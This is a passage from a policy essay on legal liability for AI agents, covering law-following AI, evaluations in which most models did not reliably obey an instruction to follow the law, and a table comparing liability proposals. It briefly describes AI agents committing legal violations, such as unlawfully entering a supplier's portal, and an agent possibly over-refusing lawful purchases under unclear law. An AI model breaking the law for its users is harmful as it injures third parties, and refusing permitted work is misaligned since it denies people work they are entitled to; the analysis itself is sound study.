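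The case for AI agents that refuse illegal orders is strongest where people are hardest to hold liable. American officials often have immunity from lawsuits, and one of the main protections against an unlawful order has been that a human employee may refuse it. A department staffed by AI agents that obey unlawful orders would lose that protection. Refusal also helps when no human is at fault, because if an agent refuses to enter a supplier's portal unlawfully, there is no break-in for anyone to answer for.

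It is uncertain whether developers can build such AI agents. In the toner test by Okamoto and colleagues, an instruction to obey the law worked fully for only one model in twelve. But the best model that Li and colleagues tested committed no serious, deliberate violations, so some training works better than an instruction to obey the law.

It is harder to say what an AI agent should do when the law is unclear. An assistant like Perplexity's that followed the law strictly might have refused to buy anything on Amazon for the five months between the injunction and the appeal ruling that cancelled it. O'Keefe and colleagues would start by requiring agents to obey the central parts of criminal, constitutional and basic tort law, rather than every law perfectly, and might let them take some legal risk. They leave open how much risk to allow and in which private settings the requirement should apply.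 A court would still have to decide who pays when an agent does something it should have refused to do.

### Who would carry the burden?

The proposals differ most in whom they burden and in whether that person can do anything about the risk.

| Proposal | Who bears the burden | Does punishment track fault? | Who gains a reason to prevent harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convict the AI agent | Whoever loses the use of it | No | Its owner, slightly |
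| Responsible Person | Usually the supplier | Yes, if the crime is neglecting a duty | The supplier |
| Objective standards | Whoever designs, runs or uses the AI agent | Only roughly, since carelessness is enough | Developers, deployers and users |
| Operational Agency | Whoever the evidence points to | Yes for carelessness, doubtful for intent | Developers and deployers |
| AI agent as employee or corporate mind | The company using it, and so its shareholders | Often not | Deployers |
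| Strict liability for known risks | Users and hired helpers, and developers for risks to society | Not for careful people | Users, who can't change the software |
| Law-following AI | Developers, and deployers in high-stakes work | Punishment matters less if the design works | Developers |

If an AI agent causes one disaster in every 10,000 tasks, a shop owner who gives it 20 tasks a year can expect one disaster in 500 years, so even a severe penalty will hardly change her behaviour. The agent's developer, with a million tasks a year, can expect 100 disasters a year and can prevent most of them with one filter.

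But some victims can't find anyone to sue, such as a person harmed by an AI agent that an anonymous user runs on a freely available model. For such cases, Abbott and Sarch suggest a compensation fund like the American one for vaccine injuries, which is funded by a tax on each vaccine. In the shop owner's case, the fund would need about $2 per task if the developer had the filter in place and $20 if it did not. A flat tax on the industry would spread that extra cost over all developers, including those that had built a filter, so the fund would have to charge each developer according to its own record.
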